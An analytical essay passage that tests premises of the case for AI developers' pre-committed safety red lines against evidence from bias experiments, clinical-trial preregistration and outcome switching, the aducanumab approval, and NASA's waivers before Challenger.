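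In his 1979 book, Elster treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, as a person might, but he largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He argued that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as political opponents or later generations. He also pointed out that a person can hand control to someone else, whereas a society usually has nobody outside it to enforce its constitution. He doubted that founders are generally calmer than their successors, because countries tend to write constitutions during crises.

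Elster's doubt about founders supports the earlier objection to premise 2, that those who draft a threshold have interests of their own. His point about enforcement applies less strictly to companies than to societies, because a company could empower outsiders, including courts, governments and customers. But the company has to choose to give them that power, and the board can still remove the red line unless it is entrenched.

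Ulysses's sailors had wax in their ears, so they could not hear him change his mind. In the Philippine experiments, the bank enforced the commitment by holding the money and applying the agreed conditions, and clients could not dismiss its staff when they wanted a different answer. A developer's employees, however, hear every new instruction from executives who may want to launch. Some employees might refuse or resign, which would do the company some harm, but this is a far less reliable safeguard than a crew that cannot hear.

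The penalty for crossing a red line is also uncertain. Crossing it may cause embarrassment, lost customers or resignations, much of it after the new revenue starts arriving. In the worked example, a delayed penalty had to be larger to have the same effect, as it would for an executive with present bias. A company that markets itself on safety has more to lose than its competitors, so the prospect of breaking a promise may deter it more. John's savers show only that a penalty that looked adequate in advance can prove far too small.

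People also make public promises for reasons other than binding themselves. In one field experiment, when others could see their choice, significantly more people agreed to give up money if they failed to follow through. An AI developer may likewise want its published framework to impress customers, regulators and possible recruits. A company with that motive could still keep its promise, but publishing a red line doesn't show that it expected to judge badly later or that it looked for a penalty large enough to stop it from crossing the line.

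The analogy is weakest when new information arrives. The case for quitting does not change during a smoker's contract, but a developer may well discover within two years that its threshold measures the wrong thing, or that a safeguard it had counted on does not work. The savings bank handled unforeseen needs fairly well by naming a few exceptions in advance and asking for a document from someone other than the client. It could name them because people were known to fall ill, lose relatives and move away. Nobody could write a similarly complete list of what a developer might learn about its models.

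## Does fixing criteria before the case arrives reduce bias?

The Philippine savings accounts restrained what people did with their money. A red line also has to restrain how people interpret evidence, and a bank can't enforce that. Some experiments have tested whether people judge a case more fairly if they choose their criteria before they see it, or before they know which answer they will want.

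### Hiring

The study closest to the argument for red lines is *Constructed Criteria* (2005), by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen. They asked participants to judge a man and a woman applying to be chief of police. One applicant was streetwise and the other had more formal education, and the researchers varied which of them was the man. Participants correctly identified who was streetwise and who was educated, but favoured the man by deciding that the job called for whichever quality he had. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, participants did the same for the woman.

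In another version, participants committed to the hiring criteria before they learned the applicants' gender, and the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the shifting criteria had helped cause the discrimination.

The staff in the invented case could do the same. They could accept the results of both the biology exam and the laboratory trial, then conclude that "able to guide a novice" had always meant laboratory work. If the company had ranked the two tests two years earlier, when nobody knew which would give the alarming result, the staff would have had to argue openly against their own ranking.

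*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reported similar behaviour in six studies of hiring and college admissions, some about gender and others about race. Participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. This let them favour one group while looking unbiased to other people and to themselves.

Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that people invent justifications for a choice while they are still evaluating the candidates, not just after choosing. A company that only asks its staff to explain a release decision afterwards may therefore be asking too late, because by then the explanation will feel like the real reason.

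Negotiators in real disputes also seem to choose standards that favor their own side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers surveyed both sides about which other districts made a fair comparison, and found a self-serving bias in the answers. But the respondents were in the middle of a negotiation, so they may have been stating a bargaining position rather than a belief.

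The hiring experiments show cause and effect clearly, but the applicants were invented and the participants had no business that depended on the choice.

### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), gave people no criteria and varied only when they found out what they would want to be true.

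*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants negotiated over a lawsuit based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had read them. Before negotiating, each wrote down what settlement a neutral third party would think fair, and guessed what a Texas judge had awarded after reading the same pages. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus.

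The pair then had half an hour to settle. Every $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth $1 of real money, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they took. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. A pair who expected similar awards from the judge had a strong reason to settle quickly to save fees.

Some participants learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before reading the testimony, and others only after reading everything and writing down their two estimates. Among pairs who knew their roles first, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others. Everyone had a side by the time the bargaining began, so the difference must have come from reading the evidence with a side already in mind. According to Autor, the researchers expected this because it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased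 estimate already made.

Earlier experiments by the same group had shown only that pairs with more biased estimates settled less often. That might be because stubborn people both make biased estimates and refuse to settle. Random assignment controls for this.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles in advance again settled less often, but the difference was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compared how well the data fit an effect like the original one and no effect, mostly favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner attributed this result to the smaller difference and still called their replication a success, which seems a little generous. The effect went in the same direction, but the original gap between 28 and 6 percent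 is a poor guide to how much a company could expect to gain.

Their data do support one part of the argument for red lines. They traced the whole effect on settlements to how participants weighed the legal arguments. People who knew their side gave more weight to the arguments that helped it, much as the evaluators in the hiring studies gave more weight to a favoured applicant's qualifications. Criteria fixed in advance are meant to prevent people from shifting the weights in this way.

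However, the experiment's support for premise 2 is easy to overstate. The people who judged more fairly had no side yet and had all the evidence in front of them, whereas someone drafting a threshold two years ahead already works for the company and has no test results. The experiment better supports a different procedure, which a developer could use in the month of the launch, in which outside specialists read the results and record a conclusion before they learn which company's model they are judging or what depends on the answer.

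### How quickly people take a side

The specialists would have to finish before learning which side they were on, because people start to favour a side very soon after joining it. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used data from 391 law students who held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant, and one acted as the justice. The instructor assigned the roles more or less at random. Afterwards the students predicted anonymously which side would win in the real court.

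More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those who had argued for the defendant. The justices fell in between. In most semesters, the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. One class had known for five days, and its two sides disagreed less, but it had also read a longer extract from the case and differed in other ways.

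In two semesters, before making their prediction, half the students saw a reminder that they had been acting as advocates and should now answer as neutral, sober observers. The reminder had no detectable effect.

Nobody knows the correct probability that the government would win, so Spamann could not tell which students were wrong. He could infer only that at least one group was biased, because groups with randomly assigned roles should not disagree systematically. A developer deciding about its own model has no opposing group for comparison. All its staff are on the same side, and if they are all biased in the same direction, their agreement will look like confirmation.

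Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" for what he found. Other researchers have seen this kind of bias persist after people give up the role, when they no longer have a motive. The students may have built a coherent story out of one side's arguments and then believed it. He thinks the cause matters little to a lawyer, who will give bad advice either way. It matters more for premise 1, which attributes bias to the commercial stake. These students had no such stake and were still biased, as were the sale agents on fixed fees.

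### Arguing against one's own case

Reminders and warnings do little, but a more demanding exercise, listing the weaknesses in one's own case, worked well in one experiment. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same motorcycle lawsuit to 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. All the students knew their roles before they read the case. Afterwards, half received a note saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge. The note asked them to list the weaknesses in theirs.

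| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed to settle in the first group and one in the second. The two sides' predictions still differed, but no longer systematically, since the defendant expected the higher award about as often as the plaintiff did.

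Babcock and colleagues had found earlier that simply telling people about the bias changed neither their estimates nor the rate of settlement. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Listing weaknesses apparently helps because it makes people look at evidence they would otherwise overlook. Other studies have found that the same kind of exercise helps reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias.

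The students had already taken a side and read the evidence, yet a few minutes of writing removed most of the measurable bias. This counts against the argument that thresholds must be set early. A company might get a similar benefit by making everyone who favours a launch write down the best reasons to think the model has crossed the threshold.

The result has limits. The note told students that their expectations were probably too favourable, so some may have changed their estimates to match what they thought the experimenters wanted. The students also did the exercise only once, in private, and estimating the judge's decision realistically saved them legal fees. Executives who had to fill in such a list before every launch might soon treat it as paperwork, and they could lose the launch if they assessed the danger accurately.

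### Failing projects

Research on failing projects fits a launch decision better than the lawsuits do, because a launch date arrives after years of work. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a course of action because it is going badly. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had business students choose which of a company's divisions should get research money, then showed them how that division had performed. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the division more money in the next round than students who had inherited the bad choice from someone else.

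In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways to reduce overcommitment to a failing marketing investment. Setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy to follow if the product missed it, helped. So did making failure less threatening to the decision maker, and judging people on how they had decided rather than on the outcome.

William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin studied managers with a failing new product in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997). The managers were strongly inclined to keep it going, and better information did not eliminate this tendency. Committing to a stopping rule before the launch reduced it, as did giving the later decision to a new manager.

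Both remedies worked, so these results give no strong reason to prefer a rule to a new decision maker. A stopping rule limits the arguments a manager can use to carry on, while a new manager has no earlier decision to defend. At an AI developer, however, an executive who arrives shortly before a launch may not be neutral, because the company hired that executive too, and Spamann's students started believing in their side within an hour. An outsider whom the company cannot dismiss would be more like the new manager in the experiment.

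Unlike a red line, the stopping rules also protected the company from its own losses. Cancelling a product that nobody is buying saves money, so the figures that trigger the rule give managers a good commercial reason to obey it. A red line may stop a product that customers badly want, to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people. Escalation research shows that companies find it hard to stop even when stopping saves money, but it provides little evidence about whether they would obey a rule when stopping is expensive.

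### From the experiments to a release decision

Uhlmann and Cohen's evaluators still preferred one gender, but they could not rig the criteria to suit that preference because they did not yet know whom the criteria would help. This suggests an answer to the objection that the people who draft a threshold also have a commercial stake. That stake can distort their choices only if they can tell which choice will favour a launch.

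A company that sets a threshold early can't predict how some parts of it will affect later launches. Two years ahead, it has little idea whether a written exam or a laboratory trial will prove more reassuring, so its ranking of the two is likely to be fairly honest. The same goes for rules about how many volunteers a trial needs, or what to do when two tests disagree. But the company does know that a higher threshold will block fewer launches. Early drafting should therefore reduce bias in the choice and weighting of tests much more than in the level of danger at which the company has to stop.

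The experiments support Premise 3 less strongly because they made it easy to satisfy. The evaluators knew in advance which kinds of qualification they would have to compare, and it was clear whether a product had met a minimum sales target. Developers often have to write a threshold before anyone has invented the test that will apply to it, and they can't rank a test they haven't thought of against other tests.

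The same participants also made both the commitment and the decision, only minutes apart, so they remembered what they had agreed to. A red line has to last much longer, possibly after the people who wrote it have left.

The small stakes make it hard to say how strong any of these effects would be at a launch. A participant in the first lawsuit experiment could win or lose a few dollars, and Spamann's students had nothing to gain from their predictions. Larger sums might make people more careful, or they might give people more reason to look for a way around the criteria. These studies did not vary the stakes, so they can't settle which.

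The more serious gap concerns premise 4. The experimenters controlled the procedure, so participants could not replace the criteria they had chosen and then judge the case by the new ones. The hiring result shows that people judge more fairly when they have committed to criteria that do not change. A developer's board can change its criteria on the day it learns the result, and medical researchers could do the same until outsiders kept a record of what they had planned to measure.

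## What happened when clinical trials had to declare their criteria in advance?

Drug companies have had to declare their trial criteria publicly for about two decades, often with far more money at stake than anyone in the hiring experiments had. The American biotechnology company Biogen estimated that its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could bring in $18 billion a year at its peak, according to the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). Like an AI developer testing its own model, a drug company usually pays for the trials used to decide whether it can sell the product.

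### Primary outcomes and registration

A clinical trial compares patients who get a treatment with similar patients who get a placebo or a different treatment. Researchers may record many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, but they name one or two as primary outcomes, which they will use to judge whether the treatment works. The others are secondary outcomes.

Researchers need to choose the outcome they will judge a treatment by before they see the results, because a useless treatment can appear to work by chance. By convention, a difference between the groups counts as statistically significant if a useless treatment would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. But a useless treatment tested on 20 unrelated outcomes has about a 64 percent chance of a significant difference on at least one of them, so researchers who choose afterward can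 often find an outcome that looks good.

To register a trial, researchers enter its design and planned outcomes in a public database, ideally before they enrol the first patient. Each entry has a date. A 1997 American law created the largest register, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. In 2005, a committee of leading medical editors made advance registration a condition of publishing in their journals.

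Researchers can still change a trial's planned outcomes after registering it. CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that 585 journals endorse, allows changes after the trial starts if the paper reports them and gives the reason. Outcome switching means publishing different outcomes from those declared. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* explains that researchers may drop the primary outcome, replace it with a secondary one or measure the same thing at a different time. Readers who don't know about the switch will think the trial succeeded on its original test.

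### Fewer positive results

The best-known sign that registration matters comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the U.S. National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8 percent). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

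Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than their primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome at the end, nearly half of the trials might have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

Around 2000, ordinary care for heart patients also improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became directly involved in running most of its large trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, researchers had used placebos about equally often in both periods, so the later treatments did not face tougher comparisons. But Kaplan and Irvin said their study could not show that registration had caused the decline.

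Their tables give two further reasons for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them probably registered partway through. The number of trials showing a reduction in deaths also fell, from five to at most one. Death is hard to redefine, so this drop would suggest that something besides reporting had changed, although the numbers are small enough that chance could explain it.

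Psychologists have tried a stricter version called the registered report, in which a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found positive results in 44 percent of registered reports and 96 percent of ordinary papers, as *Preregistration in practice* recounts. Two other comparisons, which mixed registered reports with studies whose authors had only registered a plan, found smaller gaps (48 versus 66 percent and 64 versus 79 percent).

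Some of the difference between 44 and 96 percent must come from studies that are never published. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites evidence that 98 percent of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48 percent of those with negative results. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt. Even so, it seems unlikely that ordinary psychologists' predictions are right 96 percent of the time.

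### Checking the published papers

If registration had worked as intended, published papers would match the trials' registered plans or explain any differences. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those in a protocol (the full plan) dated before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, in a registry entry.

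Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared departures in 58 trials, or 87 percent. That figure includes trials that departed only on secondary outcomes. Nineteen percent of trials left out a primary outcome altogether. The papers correctly reported 76 percent of the primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without declaring them as new. Goldacre's team did not try to judge why researchers had made the changes or whether the changes might harm patients.

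The team then sent each journal a short letter of correction for every trial with a discrepancy.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

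CONSORT listed all five journals as supporters, though the *New England Journal* denied ever requiring authors to comply. Its editors told the team that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registration, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* both said they lacked space for every registered outcome, although their papers included several unregistered ones.

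The editors of *Annals* made a better argument, that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong" and that specifying them beforehand is "not an altar at which to worship". The same worry appears in premise 5 of the argument for red lines. It is a good reason to allow changes, but not to leave them undeclared, and Goldacre and colleagues had counted every declared change as correct reporting.

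*Annals* also complained that registry entries are often vague or out of date. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol dating from before the trial began, so the team had to rely on the registry for the other 38. But if a trial's registry entry was wrong and its protocol was private, readers had no reliable way to find out what the researchers had originally promised.

### What later audits found

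Outcome switching is still common. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined dozens of audits, nearly all in medicine, and estimated that 29 to 37 percent of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Of the studies with any outcome discrepancy, only 4 to 19 percent disclosed one.

In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) used archived versions of registry entries to follow trials at German university hospitals through every stage. Researchers had changed a primary outcome at some point in 55 percent of the 292 trials sampled. In 23 percent, they had added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped one with a secondary outcome. Only two of the 161 papers that should have mentioned a change did so.

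In 41 of those trials, the paper matched the latest registry entry only because the researchers had edited the entry after the trial began. A reader who compared the two would have found nothing wrong. Readers need the earlier versions to catch such edits, and the same is true of unannounced changes to AI safety frameworks.

Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, found major changes to a primary outcome in 26 of 54 trials. In most trials with any substantial change, researchers recorded it after they had finished collecting data for the primary outcome, and in more than a third they did so after publication. In about 90 percent, they disclosed it in neither the registry nor the paper. Many of the changes only made a definition more specific, but even this lets a researcher who already has the data choose the definition that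 suits them.

The audits don't support blaming all of this on money. In the 2023 meta-analysis, industry-funded studies were less likely than others to have discrepancies, and Forbes and colleagues found the same for major changes. Holst and colleagues found the opposite. Companies may follow their plans more closely because regulators examine them, or they may just keep better records. University researchers aren't neutral either, because their careers depend on publishing.

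It is also unclear how much of the switching reflects motivated reasoning. Between 49 and 66 percent of the discrepancies in the meta-analysis favoured significant results. Some researchers may have changed their plans for good reasons and forgotten to say so, while others may have sincerely persuaded themselves that the more favourable outcome had always been the important one, and an audit can't show which happened.

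### Aducanumab

In 2015 Biogen began two identical trials of aducanumab, called EMERGE and ENGAGE. Each randomized more than 1,600 people with early Alzheimer's disease to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* describes the primary outcome as the change in a clinical score covering memory and everyday functioning. The plan included a futility analysis, in which statisticians would pool the data from both trials partway through and estimate whether the trials still had a realistic chance of success.

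In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials after an independent data monitoring committee's analysis indicated that they were unlikely to meet their primary outcome. Such a committee consists of outside experts who see the data while a trial is running, when the company and the treating doctors still don't know which patients are getting the drug.

So far the rule had worked. It had stopped a product Biogen badly wanted and spared the company the cost of finishing two trials that looked hopeless, much as the stopping rules in the marketing experiments saved money on failing products.

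Biogen then expanded its analysis and reversed its conclusion in October 2019. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22 percent less than those on placebo, so the trial met its primary outcome. In ENGAGE, according to *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?*, the high-dose group had done slightly worse than the placebo group. Biogen had a fair reason to look again, because pooling two trials makes sense only if their results are similar, and these were not. But the company had no rule written in advance for resolving such a conflict, and it was now interpreting the conflict in its own favour.

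Biogen had help from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States. The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. They also wrote a joint briefing for the outside specialists who advise the agency. The consumer group Public Citizen (2020) complained that this collaboration had "dangerously compromised the independence and objectivity" of the FDA's reviewers.

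When the specialists met in November 2020, ten voted that EMERGE could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reported that the FDA statistician Tristan Massie recommended against approval. On 7 April 2021 a council of senior FDA experts also responded unfavourably to standard approval.

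Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it would consider the drug for accelerated approval instead. Under this procedure, the agency can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA used the reduction of amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, as the surrogate endpoint and approved aducanumab on 7 June.

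Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, gave the agency's reasons in a memo to the specialists, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021). He wrote that there was substantial evidence that the drug removed plaque, that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients, and that patients had a tremendous unmet need. No new Alzheimer's treatment had won approval since 2003. He added that staff had discussed the accelerated route earlier in the drug's development. BioPharma-Reporter's *Insights into FDA's decision to approve Biogen's Aduhelm* (2021) noted that Peter Stein, who directed the FDA's office of new drugs, agreed that the clinical evidence was "not sufficiently compelling or persuasive" for standard approval but supported accelerated approval.

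Critics objected to the evidence and the timing. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease*, a later review, argues that analyses done after the fact should be used to suggest hypotheses, not to decide whether a drug works. It also reports doubts about whether removing plaque helps patients. The House committees criticised the FDA for changing course late, after nine months of considering standard approval. The FDA never consulted its specialists on the new basis for approval. Three of them resigned, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

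The trials' primary outcome stayed the same. The accelerated route was closer to an escape clause than to a changed criterion, because its conditions had existed for years before Biogen applied. But the FDA turned to it only when the drug was failing the ordinary test, and the "reasonably likely" standard leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The officials who had to interpret that standard had also been working closely with Biogen.

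The next obstacle was Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. Biogen had expected Medicare patients to make up more than 85 percent of its target market and calculated that the drug could cost the programme $12 billion in one year. In April 2022 the agency that runs Medicare limited coverage to patients in randomized trials. *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that Biogen discontinued aducanumab in January 2024, saying it was reprioritising its resources and had no concerns about safety or efficacy.

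### Who checks, and who can refuse

A dated public record made it possible to catch outcome switching, but only if someone compared the paper with the record. In one trial described in the 2023 meta-analysis, researchers tried to reduce discrepancies by sending peer reviewers information about a study's registration, but this made no detectable difference. *Discrepancy review* tested whether journals could instead assign one reviewer to compare the paper with its registration, which makes a particular person responsible for the check. The study was designed to test whether this arrangement was practical, so it can't settle whether it works.

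Journals have more power to enforce registration because they can refuse a paper, but they have used it unevenly. A journal that wants to publish an important trial has a reason to overlook missing registration. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined five psychiatry journals that required registration before a trial began. Of 181 published trials covered by the requirement, 21 were unregistered and another 61 were registered late, about half of those by a year or more.

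The committee monitoring Biogen's trials had a rule to follow and no product to sell, and Biogen accepted its result. But the committee's authority ended with the trials, and Biogen and the FDA then decided between themselves what the later data meant and which measure should count. An AI developer that asked outsiders to apply a threshold would have the same problem if it kept the right to reinterpret the results after the outsiders had reported them.

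Registered reports go further because the journal commits to publishing a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. The researchers will be published either way, so they have much less to gain by changing the criteria. Drug companies can't have the same deal, because a regulator that promised to approve a drug whatever the trial found would be useless. The companies will always have a stake in the result, which makes it more important that someone else decides whether the drug has passed.

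## How did NASA's own flight criteria give way before Challenger and Columbia?

NASA wrote safety criteria for the space shuttle years before Challenger and Columbia were destroyed and their crews killed, and its officials decided whether each flight met them. Many of these criteria were much more definite than "able to guide a novice". NASA had no shareholders, but it had paying customers and a launch schedule. The shuttle is therefore a good test of premise 4, that an organisation doesn't change its criteria when they constrain it.

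Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, with seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber rings, called O-rings. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed.

### From a backup seal to a waiver

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) quotes a June 1977 NASA requirement that nearly all shuttle systems be at least "fail-safe", meaning that a shuttle could still end its mission safely after a failure. For the booster joints, the second O-ring had to hold if the first one leaked.

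Tests cast doubt on this the same year. When engineers filled a booster case with water under pressure, the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. The gap could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters, and one of its engineers, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more warnings over the next 15 months, and the Commission found no reply to them.

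In 1980 NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1R, the category for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle but which had a backup. NASA acknowledged in the entry that nobody knew whether the backup, a second ring, would seal once the pressure in the motor passed 40 percent of its maximum. After further tests, Marshall accepted that it could not count on the second ring, and in December 1982 it moved the joint to Criticality 1, the category for parts with no backup.

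This reclassification was honest and made the joint's status stricter. But a Criticality 1 part did not meet the fail-safe requirement, so the boosters now needed a waiver, which is formal permission to fly without meeting it. NASA granted one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next shuttle flight. Two NASA officials told the Commission's staff that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who approved the waiver at headquarters, denied that it was connected to the flight and recalled that everyone had thought the boosters were among the least worrying parts of the shuttle.

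Many managers continued to believe that the backup would fail only in the rare case that the parts of a joint fitted together as badly as the specifications allowed. Most problem reports encouraged this belief because they still listed the joint as 1R. According to the Rogers Commission, Marshall's tracking system still listed it that way five weeks after the accident.

### How damage became acceptable

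The designers assumed that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5 percent.

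On a flight in April 1985, gas eroded the first of two O-rings in a nozzle joint at the rear of a booster by 0.171 inches. The maximum forecast two months earlier was 0.070 inches. The first ring had never sealed. The gas also eroded the second ring, but that ring held.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded in July by imposing a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem was serious enough to stop launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant he had to check whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience and whether earlier analyses still held, which was a much easier condition to meet. The Commission's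 table of flights shows that hot gas left marks on nozzle O-rings in five of the six.

NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, but those managers did not know about this one. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although engineers were still looking for a solution. The Commission's chairman asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had recommended this, and Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected the request. Marshall's tracking staff nevertheless recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, and Mulloy said this error was why the constraint did not come up in the readiness review.

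The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this way of deciding to Russian roulette. The shuttles' 24 flights without disaster were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on every launch would get through 24 flights more than a third of the time. The erosion of the rings was better evidence about the risk, and the erosion was getting worse.

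### The launch schedule

NASA had promised routine, economical flights and had once planned to launch a shuttle every week. By 1985 its goal was to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It managed nine in 1985, with difficulty, and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission concluded that the need to meet customers' launch dates may sometimes have obscured engineering concerns.

The schedule also affected other safety decisions. Two shuttles were due to carry spacecraft in May 1986, each with a new upper-stage rocket called Centaur. If they missed that date, they would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. NASA had already granted several safety waivers for Centaur and left out improvements planned for the military version. After Challenger, it set aside more than $75 million for operational and safety improvements to the two rockets.

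The pressure to launch Challenger came from goals NASA had set for itself. The Commission questioned everyone with a key role in the decision and found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The afternoon before the launch, Thiokol engineers heard that the temperature in Florida might be about 26°F (–3°C) when Challenger took off. The coldest previous launch had been in January 1985, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past rings in both boosters. Cold rubber recovers its shape slowly. In a Thiokol laboratory test later in 1985, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with a moving metal surface. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

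That evening Thiokol's engineers explained their concerns to NASA by telephone. Their vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that no launch rule covered joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing a new one on the eve of a launch. He said a 53°F limit might prevent NASA from flying until April.

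The motor did have a written temperature limit, 40 to 90°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, thought NASA could not fly below it. Mulloy said the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald replied that so much propellant would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold, so Mulloy's reading would leave the rest of the motor almost unprotected.

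Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. At lift-off the joints were at about 31°F (–1°C).

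Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its motors were ready. That night "the roles kind of switched", and his team tried to prove that the motor would fail, but could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal of the burden of proof, and Feynman pointed out that proving failure would have been impossible, because even on the fatal flight five of the joints held. An organisation that requires proof of danger before it stops a flight will go ahead on unclear evidence that would stop it if it required proof of safety.

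The managers had some reason to doubt the engineers. Boisjoly had no figures for the added risk, and soot had also passed an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. But the managers had compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and only three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above.

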